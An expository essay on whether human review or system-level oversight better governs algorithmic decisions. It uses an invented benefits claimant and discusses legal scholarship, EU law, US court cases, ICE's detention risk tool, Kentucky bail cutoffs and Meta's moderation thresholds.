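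If people and software are to work together, Green would also require the agency to prove that the combination works, and would presume until then that human review doesn't work. Developers would study how lay people use the algorithm, then how practitioners use it in a laboratory, before officials could apply it to real cases. Afterwards the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

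Green suggests using existing procedures to get public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires its departments to get the city council's consent, after discussion at a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. US federal agencies could publish a proposed algorithm and respond to comments, as they do with new regulations. Green admits that nobody has worked out how to get robust public participation in governing algorithms. He therefore holds his own remedy to a lower standard than human review, which must be shown to work in advance. He could answer that public approval has democratic value even when it doesn't improve decisions, but defenders of review make a similar argument about being heard by a person.

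### Posts, appeals and upstream choices

Social media platforms make even more decisions than benefits agencies. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a shift from "posts-as-trumps", which treats each post as a question of one speaker's rights, to balancing interests across the whole platform. Moderators will inevitably make mistakes at that scale, so the balancing includes choosing which kind of mistake to risk.

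Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, applied this to regulation. She argues that regulators and scholars picture moderation as a sort of court, where staff apply written rules to individual posts and users appeal. Lawmakers who share this picture keep giving users more rights in individual cases. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to concentrate on decisions made before any particular case arises, such as how confident a platform's software must be to remove a post without human review. An appeal can restore one post, but the confidence level roughly determines how many acceptable posts the software will delete for each batch of forbidden ones it catches.

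Klonick replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that the scholars Douek criticises never held this view. Douek bases her "standard picture" on eight works out of hundreds. Klonick wrote one of them, and stated there in 2018 that an automatic process does the "vast majority" of moderation. Douek also quotes the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt on lawyers' habit of demanding hearings. Klonick says Langvardt was only describing the habit and went on to say that individual challenges would not lead to anything systemic.

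Much of this dispute is about credit. If Klonick is right, Douek's ideas are less original but no less sound, and Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system. Her more practical objection is that individual decisions are parts of that system, so anyone who wants to understand or govern it has to consider them too. She worries that users could lose the transparency and procedural protections that advocates fought for if the two approaches are presented as alternatives. She is also wary of the government agency that Douek would set up to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

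Douek's argument seems stronger for posts than for benefits, because losing one post usually does its author little harm, while Marta could lose her home over one claim.

### A right to a good machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers whether the law should guarantee that a person decides. He examines several possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. He would usually prefer to give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

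In statistics, scores are well calibrated if events happen as often as the scores predict, so 63 in 100 claims with Marta's score of 0.63 would be invalid. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because a model that gave every claimant the city's average rate of invalid claims would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling claimants apart. Huq means more than this statistical property, since he also expects the right to address due process, privacy and discrimination.

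The right would belong to an individual, but proving a violation would take evidence from many cases. Marta's bank statements would not be enough, because someone would have to compare scores with outcomes for thousands of claimants, using records that the city holds. If she won, the city might have to repair its model, which no appeals officer can order. She might still not get her money, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives high scores to some valid claims. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he agrees with Binns that decisions requiring ethical judgment or attention to context still need a person.

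### The MABA-MABA trap

Crick's list of the roles a human in the loop can have comes from Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They object less to human review itself than to how carelessly lawmakers require it. Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). A lawmaker might see from such a list that software is consistent but inflexible while people are flexible but inconsistent, and add a human reviewer to get the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, because the combination has problems of its own. Marta's investigator could judge a late bank statement flexibly if she had an hour and a blank form, but with forty files to clear and the refusal already filled in, she may add little more than a signature.

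Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the combination of person and machine as a whole, starting with what the person is there to do. The roles they list include protecting dignity and being a "warm body". Different roles need different arrangements. A reviewer who is supposed to catch errors needs time and independent information, while one who is supposed to give claimants a hearing has to talk to them. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have dealt successfully with people and machines together, and use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

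The three have very different opinions of machines. In a footnote, Crootof calls Price "techno-utopian", and Price calls the other two a "progress-hating monster". Together they take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision, so their warning doesn't depend on a low opinion of human reviewers.

### If reviewers were excellent

If Marta's city hired investigators who noticed every mistake in every file they opened, much of Green's case would fail. His presumption against review depends on evidence that reviewers do badly, and so does most of his complaint about false security, since people would be right to feel safer about files that such investigators had reviewed. The Wisconsin court's trust in judges would also be more reasonable if judges could tell when COMPAS was wrong. Green grants that better design may improve review, such as having officials make a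 preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. He doubts that it can solve the problem, partly because agencies buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it.

Even good investigators never see the file of Marta's neighbour, who hid some income but scored 0.41, below the cutoff. They can't choose the cutoff either. Deciding whether to trouble ten more honest claimants to catch one more dishonest one means considering all claimants, which an investigator can't do from a single file.

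Even excellent judges wouldn't make decisions consistent. As Mashaw points out, two judges can disagree about a borderline claim without either making a mistake, so reducing errors won't remove the difference. A common rule would. The disability programme could decide claims using a grid based on age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity, but one claimant might then win at 45 while an otherwise similar claimant loses at 44. The agency adopted a looser grid that lets officials depart from it in several ways.

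Green adds that excellent review would make an unjust system harder to oppose. If police use facial recognition mainly on Black residents, the police chief can defend the practice more easily when investigators discard every false match. This objection applies only to uses that would be wrong even if they were perfectly accurate. Paying benefits to the people entitled to them is a sound purpose, so there is no harm in a better payment system being easier to defend. Green also thinks that review would let leaders avoid responsibility even if it worked reliably. This is a real risk, but an agency can have both careful reviewers and leaders who answer for the system, and his own proposal allows for both.

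The arguments that hold even if reviewers are excellent are therefore reasons to add system-level oversight. Anyone who also wants to cut back individual review needs the evidence that reviewers do badly, or an argument that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. Mashaw's reasoning supports moving money to quality checks when the claims under review are mostly borderline. But Marta's claim was valid and her rent depended on it, so by his reasoning refusing her was a serious error. A checker who sampled her file might have found only that the investigator had applied the 14-day rule correctly.

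## The case for keeping both

Two things went wrong with Marta's claim. The city had a rule for refusing people whose bank statements came late, and nobody asked why hers were late. An appeals officer could ask about the delay but couldn't change the rule, and a softer rule next year wouldn't correct the decision on her claim. People who want both individual review and oversight of the rules think the city has to show separately that it set up the system properly and that it treated Marta properly, because it could do one without the other.

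### Kaminski's three concerns

The best-known version of this argument is Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019), which sorts the reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions into three groups. Instrumental concerns are about results, such as errors, bias and discrimination. Dignitary concerns are about respect for the person affected. Justificatory concerns are about whether the decision's reasoning is legitimate. Kaminski thinks instrumental concerns dominate the debate and that many writers dismiss the other two.

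Kaminski's *Binary Governance*, excerpted on Wikibase Personal data, includes several versions of the dignitary concern. One, which she calls largely European, is that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects. Another, close to Binns's point about individual justice, is that sorting people into categories fails to treat them as individuals. Kaminski also worries about autonomy, because a profile can narrow the options someone sees, and people who don't know why a company is targeting them are easier to manipulate.

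She illustrates the justificatory concern with a driver who is speeding to the hospital. A police officer can decide that the emergency matters even if the procedure doesn't mention it, while a machine might not treat it as relevant. The Dutch drivers who could no longer get a fine reduced on the grounds that a traffic sign was missing had this kind of complaint.

Audits, technical requirements and oversight boards address instrumental concerns because they can find errors and bias across many cases. But if Marta's city had an excellent model that wrongly flagged one valid claim in ten thousand, the person with that claim would still want to know why the city refused it and to respond to the refusal. Hearings would meet that demand but, as Mashaw argued, they can't secure accuracy across a whole caseload. So Kaminski proposes combining regulation of whole systems with individual due process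 rights, which are rights to fair procedures such as notice and a chance to contest the decision. She wants regulators and companies to develop the systemic part jointly, through collaborative governance, and insists that the public and the people affected be able to hold both to account.

The concerns don't each match a single remedy. A job seeker whom a site never shows a vacancy has suffered one of Kaminski's dignitary harms, but she has no refusal to appeal, so only someone who examines the whole site is likely to help her. In Marta's case, the justificatory concern requires the city to give her a reason for applying the 14-day limit to her and to give the public a reason for having the limit at all.

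Kaminski also argues that individual rights help people oversee the system. She treats the EU's GDPR as an example of the combined approach. It gives people rights such as those in Article 22 and also makes organisations assess the impact of risky data processing. But organisations mostly use those assessments internally or discuss them with regulators, and the public rarely sees them. Journalists and campaign groups therefore have to work out what the system is doing as a whole from what individuals learn by using their rights. Kaminski admits that this is slow and expensive, but she thinks a story about one person may persuade the public more easily than an agency's statistics.

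This second argument matters for readers who care only about results. They have no reason to pay for hearings out of respect for claimants, but they might if hearings helped expose a bad model. Kaminski also expects the two parts to conflict at times. For example, a reviewer in Marta's city who excuses late statements is being fair to one claimant but makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether the city treats similar people alike.

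### Denver's street and Denver's taxes

American courts drew a similar line long before agencies automated benefits decisions. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the cost of paving a street to the owners of the land along it. The owners could send in written objections, but the city council fixed the charges without giving them a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that this denied them due process, because each owner was entitled to argue against the charge before it became final, however briefly, and to offer evidence if necessary, however informally.

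In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and an owner objected that he had been given no hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in adopting it, and that their protection is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished the paving case, *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

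By this reasoning, Marta should get a hearing about whether her bank froze her account, but not about whether the cutoff should be 0.60. That seems sensible, since the city can't hold a hearing on the cutoff for every claimant. But Holmes assumed that people who disliked a rule could take it up with those who made it. Denver's property owners knew their valuations had gone up, while the residents of Marta's city don't know there is a cutoff, and the official who picked it never stood for election.

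*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) is the clearest example of the two procedures working together. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for federal disability benefits. To refuse her, the agency had to show that she could still do other work and that enough suitable jobs existed. Vocational experts used to testify about jobs at individual hearings, and similar claimants sometimes got different answers. In 1978 the agency began using a rule, the grid that Mashaw discussed, to decide whether enough jobs existed. An administrative judge found that Campbell could do light work, applied the grid and refused her claim.

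An appeals court objected that the agency had not named specific jobs that Campbell could do. The Supreme Court sided with the agency. The number of jobs in the national economy is the same for every claimant, so the agency could decide it once, by rule, instead of at every hearing. Campbell still had a right to a hearing on what she could do, and claimants could offer evidence that the grid did not fit them. The Supreme Court relied on these opportunities when it approved the grid.

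The agency in *Campbell* had published the grid as a regulation, so a claimant's lawyer could read it and see which facts mattered. But Marta's 0.63 combines facts about her with general judgments about how much those facts should count, and her refusal letter doesn't separate them.

### Citron on software that escapes both procedures

Citron (2008, *Technological Due Process*) argues that automated systems make general rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that normally apply to each. People should get notice and a chance to be heard when their own case is decided, and a public process in which to object when a new general rule is made. Software weakens the individual hearing because claimants often don't learn how the computer reached its result, and hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. It weakens public rulemaking because programmers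 inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts can't review. Citron reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software.

She also finds a problem in the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure someone is owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of an additional safeguard against the government's costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would charge €200,000 to find out why Marta's city refuses valid claims like hers, and that the city owes her €4,000. The investigation looks far too expensive for her case, and for the next claimant's too. But if the same fault costs 500 people €4,000 a year each, the city is wrongly keeping €2 million a year, a total that a court considering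 one claimant at a time may never add up.

Citron proposes changes to both the hearing and the software. Hearing officers should explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, and the software should keep an audit trail, a record of the rules it applied, so that claimants can contest them. She also wants agencies to test their systems. In her "inquisitorial" model of quality control, the agency has to look for faults itself instead of waiting for claimants to prove them. She thinks this can replace some, but not all, of what a contested hearing used to do.

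Much of this concerns software that encodes written law, which an expert can check against the statute. Marta's score comes from a model trained on old files, so there is no statute to check it against. An audit trail would show her inputs and her score, but not whether the weights were reasonable. The argument that software mixes the two procedures is stronger in her case. By choosing which old files counted as invalid claims, the builders made something close to a general rule about who deserves suspicion, without any public process.

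Thirteen years later, Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, worried that this list of procedural remedies was too narrow. Governments justify giving power to agencies partly because agencies have expertise and can adapt quickly. An agency that hands its judgment to software gives up part of that justification. Calo and Citron think an agency should adopt such a tool only when it strengthens the qualities that make the agency legitimate. In Marta's city, this would mean asking whether the department should be scoring claims at all before turning to review or audit.

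### Drivers and couriers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers the about 43 million people in the EU who get work through companies such as Uber and Bolt, combines the two kinds of control more explicitly than most laws. Its rules on algorithms protect freelancers as well as employees. They apply to systems that "take or support" important decisions, so a platform can't avoid them by having a staff member confirm what the software recommends.

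Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals mainly with oversight of the system as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate, with the involvement of workers' representatives, how its automated decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must employ enough staff for this, give them the training and authority to override decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that decisions have violated someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, including, where appropriate, changing the system or ceasing to use it. The article also covers single cases by requiring a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a person's account.

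Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive lets a worker demand an explanation of a single decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to clarify it. The platform must give written reasons for serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers can also request a review, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024). If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if correction isn't possible.

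The directive also fixes part of what Kaminski criticised in the GDPR. When platforms assess the impact of their data processing, they must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the finished assessment. The improvement is smaller for freelancers. Article 10 gives "workers' representatives" a role in the evaluation, but the directive defines them as representatives of people with an employment relationship. If a platform's couriers are all genuinely self-employed, they will have individual rights to an explanation and a review, but there may be nobody to take part in the evaluation on their behalf.

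Couriers need that evaluation for harms that aren't communicated to them as decisions. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces such as Upwork for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Search rankings and ratings affect who gets offered work. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see the harm clearly enough to challenge it. Someone whose ranking slips from the first page of results to the fourth receives no decision letter to contest under Article 11.

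Most of these rights do not yet apply in practice. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 missed the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. The Netherlands, where the courts and the privacy authority have dealt with Uber, isn't among the four.

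The delay matters because a directive generally binds companies only through national law. Until a country implements the directive, a courier there usually can't sue a platform under Article 11 and has to rely on the GDPR or existing national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". Countries that miss the deadline risk fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

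### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decisions, including those on benefits, jobs, education and migration. Article 14 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Some of these powers apply to a single case and others to the whole system, and the article doesn't specify whether one person should hold them all. Marta's investigator could reverse a recommendation, but she would probably not be the one to stop the system for the entire city.

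Article 27 requires an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before its first use. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. Most private employers therefore don't have to do this assessment for their hiring software, although Article 14 applies to it. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the risks to them. It must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, so whoever writes it has to consider how the organisation will handle individual cases. The organisation sends the results to a regulator and updates the information if it thinks something has changed. Neither article gives Marta a right to have someone review her claim, so she would have to rely on the GDPR or her ordinary right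 of appeal.

These duties were to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. High-risk systems that form part of regulated products have until August 2, 2028. If Marta's city were in the EU, it could run its model for another year before either article applied to it.

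Other EU laws also combine the two kinds of control. The Digital Services Act, for example, gives users of online platforms a right to complain and requires the largest platforms to assess their risks. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR together still don't cover every algorithmic tool that a conventional employer might use to manage staff. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to require both risk assessments and independent human review.

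### Paying for both

The obvious objection to keeping both is cost. Marta's city already has overworked investigators, and money it spends on auditors can't go toward hiring more investigators. If one kind of control prevents far more harm than the other, splitting the money between them wastes some of it.

Defenders can reply that individual review and oversight of thresholds sometimes save each other money. The grid in *Campbell* spared the agency from hearing experts on the same question thousands of times. In the invented example above, the city would go on handling appeals from many of those 500 people every year until somebody fixed the fault. Reviews also don't have to cover everything. The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision only for the most serious measures, such as closing an account, and otherwise leaves it to workers to ask for a review. There is also a little evidence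 that consultation needn't slow a business down. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are a small sample, however, and consulting employees about their own work is easier than consulting benefit claimants.

Small organisations have a stronger case against paying for both, because an audit costs nearly as much for 300 claimants as for 300,000. Article 27 helps a little by letting organisations rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but a town that copies another town's assessment may learn nothing about its own claimants.

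How much the remaining cost matters depends on whether Kaminski's argument is right. If review exists only to catch errors, the city should pay for either review or audits, whichever catches more per euro. If Marta is owed an answer whether or not review finds an error, the city can't cancel her hearing because an audit would catch more errors for the same money, just as a court can't cancel trials to pay for crime prevention. The city could still decide how long the hearing should be.

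### Each half as an excuse for neglecting the other

The other objection is that officials who have two safeguards may rely on whichever is cheaper or more visible. Green made this complaint about review, but it could also apply to audits. A department with a favourable audit might tell claimants that the system is sound and cut the appeals staff. Legislators may also trade one safeguard for the other, as Colorado's did when they kept human review and dropped regular impact assessments.

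Defenders of keeping both safeguards can answer that having only one gives an organisation an even better excuse. The Dutch student grants agency could point to its analysts as a defence for as long as its discriminatory rule lasted. A duty to test the rule would have removed that defence. But this only works if the second duty is effective in practice, and EU law is weak here. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the usual methods of checking compliance can't easily show whether oversight under Article 14 is "effective". Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that neither law does enough to make human overseers part of an organisation's governance.

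A better answer is to connect the two duties, so that neglecting one creates problems under the other. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive does this by requiring a platform that has violated individual workers' rights to take steps to prevent further violations. It also gives the evaluation to people outside management, who have their own reasons to complain. Their influence is still limited, because the directive requires their involvement but not their agreement. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over whether and how employers introduce such systems, because telling workers about a system shortly before it arrives gives them no real influence.

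The connection in Article 27 of the AI Act is looser, because the assessment has to describe human oversight but doesn't have to show that it works. Marta's city could truthfully write that an investigator examines every flagged claim and that claimants can appeal, without telling the regulator that the investigator has forty files to clear that day.

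## How much cutoffs, queues and defaults settle before review

Marta's investigator can correct only the recommendations that reach her, and other people's choices determined how many of those would be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her city receives 100,000 claims a year, 5,000 of them invalid. Under a strict cutoff, the software recommends refusing 10,000 claims, of which 3,500 are invalid and 6,500 are valid. The other 1,500 invalid claims score below the cutoff, so the city pays them.

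A looser cutoff requires a higher score before the software recommends refusal. The software now recommends refusing 5,000 claims, of which 2,750 are invalid and 2,250 are valid. The city pays 2,250 invalid claims, 750 more than before, but the software no longer recommends refusing 4,250 valid ones.

Suppose the city keeps the strict cutoff and hires reviewers who overturn 5 percent of the recommendations and are right every time. They approve 500 valid claims, but the city still refuses the other 6,000. To match the looser cutoff, they would have to approve 4,250 of the 6,500 valid claims, or about 65 percent, which means overturning more than four in ten of the recommendations they see.

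| | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cutoff, no review | 6,500 | 1,500 |
| Strict cutoff, reviewers overturn 5% and are always right | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Looser cutoff, no review | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Strict cutoff, reviewers rescue 65% of valid claims | about 2,250 | 1,500 |

### The costs behind a cutoff

Whether the looser cutoff is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid, C_refuse the cost of refusing a valid claim, and C_pay the cost of paying an invalid one. Refusing a claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_refuse, because the refusal is a mistake only if the claim is valid. Paying it has an expected cost of p × C_pay. Refusal is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

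p ≥ C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_pay)

If a wrong refusal and a wrong payment are equally bad, the city should refuse at 0.5 or above. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad, the city should refuse only at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and above.

The rule can also be used to work out what costs a cutoff implies. Marta's city uses 0.60, which is the right cutoff for someone who thinks a wrong refusal is one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. Nobody in the city said that, since the head of the benefits department chose the number partly to suit the investigators' budget. With a cutoff of 0.8, the software would have left Marta alone, since her score was 0.63. Any cutoff implies a view of how bad each error is, though who ought to decide that is a separate question.

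The strict cutoff looks hard to defend by this test. It recommends refusing 5,000 more claims than the looser one, and only 750 of them, or 15 percent, are invalid. Refusing all 5,000 makes sense only if a wrong payment is more than five and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The rule needs well-calibrated scores. It also assumes that a mistake does the same harm to everyone, although a wrong refusal hurts someone with no savings far more than someone with plenty. It covers only the choice between refusing and paying. If a flag leads to a phone call instead of a refusal, a wrong flag does much less harm, and the city can reasonably flag claims at a far lower score.

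### When review does better

Changing the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, because the software treats everyone with the same score alike. Reviewers can reduce both kinds if they know facts that the score doesn't reflect, such as Marta's frozen bank account.

Suppose the city keeps the strict cutoff and its reviewers phone all 10,000 claimants. The calls lead them to approve 80 percent of the valid claims, but also 10 percent of the invalid ones. The city then refuses 1,300 valid claims and pays 1,850 invalid ones. Both numbers are lower than under the looser cutoff, and no other cutoff on the same score could lower both.

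At 20 minutes each, the calls would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year, whereas changing a cutoff takes almost no work. The reviewers would also overturn more than half of the software's recommendations, and at that point Green would tell the city to fix the software or stop using it. Reviewers who see only the fields the software has already used can add much less. They might notice a typing error or an odd combination of facts, but they can't learn why a bank statement was late without asking.

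The city could also combine the two. With the looser cutoff, reviewers would have half as many files and could spend twice as long on each, so whoever sets the cutoff also affects how good the review can be.

### Removing "release" from a detention tool

Agencies rarely know which of their refusals were wrong, so nobody can fill in the table above for an actual city. But researchers can study what happens to decisions when an agency changes a setting and leaves its staff free to disagree.

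US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a default in the software its officers use when deciding whether to detain or release people who may face deportation. The software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, has been in use since 2012 and makes recommendations based on factors such as criminal history and the likelihood of fleeing. It could originally recommend detention, release, or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option. According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the agency said it made the change to align its processes with the president's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement.

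*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) examined how decisions changed at that date. ICE had also changed the software to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers could still override the recommendation but did so only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

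Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain. A recommendation to release still mattered, because some officers accepted it, and many of the people they released would not have got out if the software had recommended detention. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never override a recommendation to detain. In one study he cites, judges deciding on bail overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and over half of those to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may differ because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

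The Obama administration had introduced the software partly to nudge officers towards less detention. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), a study of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, found that officers objected more often when the software rated someone low-risk than when it rated someone high-risk. Early objections were so frequent that officials kept adding, deleting and reweighting factors to reduce them, and the software went through 19 versions in those years. Evans and Koulish (2020), who were the first to obtain the algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences had come to influence it more than any measure of risk.

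Reviewers can change a default by departing from it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that ICE officers were already departing from the software's recommendations in February 2017, a month after Trump's inauguration, and that this led to the software change in June. On that account, ICE partly wrote into the software what its officers were already doing.

It is hard to say how much the default did by itself. Hausman's method looks for a sudden break at one date, which a gradual hardening of attitudes over several months would not easily produce. But ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, and he can't separate the two effects. His data also contain no demographic information, so he can't tell whether the change affected some nationalities more than others. The fall in releases doesn't show how many of the additional detentions were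 mistakes, because that depends on who would have fled or committed a crime if released. The same change would probably have had a smaller effect in an agency whose officers wanted to release people.

In June 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, published more recent figures, which HSToday summarises. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the software recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3 percent. Officers may have agreed with the software, and the law requires detention in some cases, so the low rate does not prove that they were deferring to it. In a sample of 266 of these releases, the inspector general found that staff had not sufficiently justified 71 percent. Officers who release someone against the recommendation have to explain why, and an inspector may criticise the explanation years later, a risk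 they avoid by following the recommendation to detain.

The same report also found that officers never ran the assessment for 33 percent of the people ICE detained in fiscal 2023, which limited the software's influence. The Newark office assessed everyone, while Denver assessed about a quarter. The office that supervised the process had disbanded in January 2017, five months before ICE removed "release", and nobody had taken over its job. ICE accepted a recommendation to assign a new office, but the official entry for *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used* lists that recommendation as open.

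### Kentucky's cutoff for bail

A change in Kentucky makes the effect of a threshold easier to isolate. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, court officers used a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the points.

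In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the points. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The legislature had in effect chosen a cutoff of 14. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation for release without money bail ("lenient bail") covered 90 percent of cases, whereas judges had previously granted it in 32 percent. A cutoff of 4 would have matched their existing practice. Both cutoffs are compatible with the same risk predictions, so the choice between them was a policy decision.

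Albright used data on about 131,000 cases to compare defendants below the cutoff, for whom the recommendation was new, with high-risk defendants above it, for whom nothing had changed. The share of defendants below the cutoff who received lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise.

She then looked at cases close to the cutoff, where a defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are nearly the same. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. Part of that gap came from the risk labels, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cutoff and "high" for those just above it. The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law, so she estimates that the recommendation added 6.2.

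Even that may be slightly too high, since the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail in these marginal cases by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16 percent, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

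The judges mostly knew the risk levels already, so they learned little about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright explains its effect through blame. In her model, a judge weighs the consequences of detaining someone against those of releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. This is close to the cost rule for benefit claims, except that the consequences are damage to the judge's own reputation. A mistaken release is visible, while nobody can check whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. When the legislature recommends release, a judge can blame the legislature if something goes wrong. Leniency then does less damage to the judge's reputation, so the defendant's risk must be higher before the judge demands money.

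The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have complied because they thought the legislature had the right to set policy, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason. One of Albright's checks counts strongly against the idea that judges were simply learning about risk. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even for people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors, who were obviously low-risk to anyone on the phone.

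The same reasoning may help explain why ICE officers rarely overrode a recommendation to detain. An officer who released someone against the software's advice would take the blame for anything that person did next. Albright quotes a school therapist on ignoring such a warning: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk".

Kentucky's judges did not always follow the new default, however, and still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief on Kentucky and Virginia (American Constitution Society, 2018) reports that risk tools in both states recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges also varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings are compatible with Albright's results, because she measured the first bail decision, and easier bail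 terms need not change how many people end up in jail. But they are a reason not to assume that a cutoff settles the decisions that follow.

The Kentucky evidence has other limits. Albright's data cover less than three months before the change. The law, about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she had to exclude those offences. Her design can show that the cutoff changed decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

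### Meta's confidence threshold

Kentucky's recommendations went to judges, but on a social media platform software often removes a post before anyone has looked at it. The cutoff then determines the outcome unless the user appeals. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its systems would require much higher confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. The company said it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user report before acting.

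No plausible number of appeals would have had the same effect. If a user has to notice a removal, object and wait for an answer, most wrongly removed posts will probably stay down. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. The worked example has the same trade-off, since the looser cutoff spares 4,250 valid claims and lets through 750 more invalid ones.

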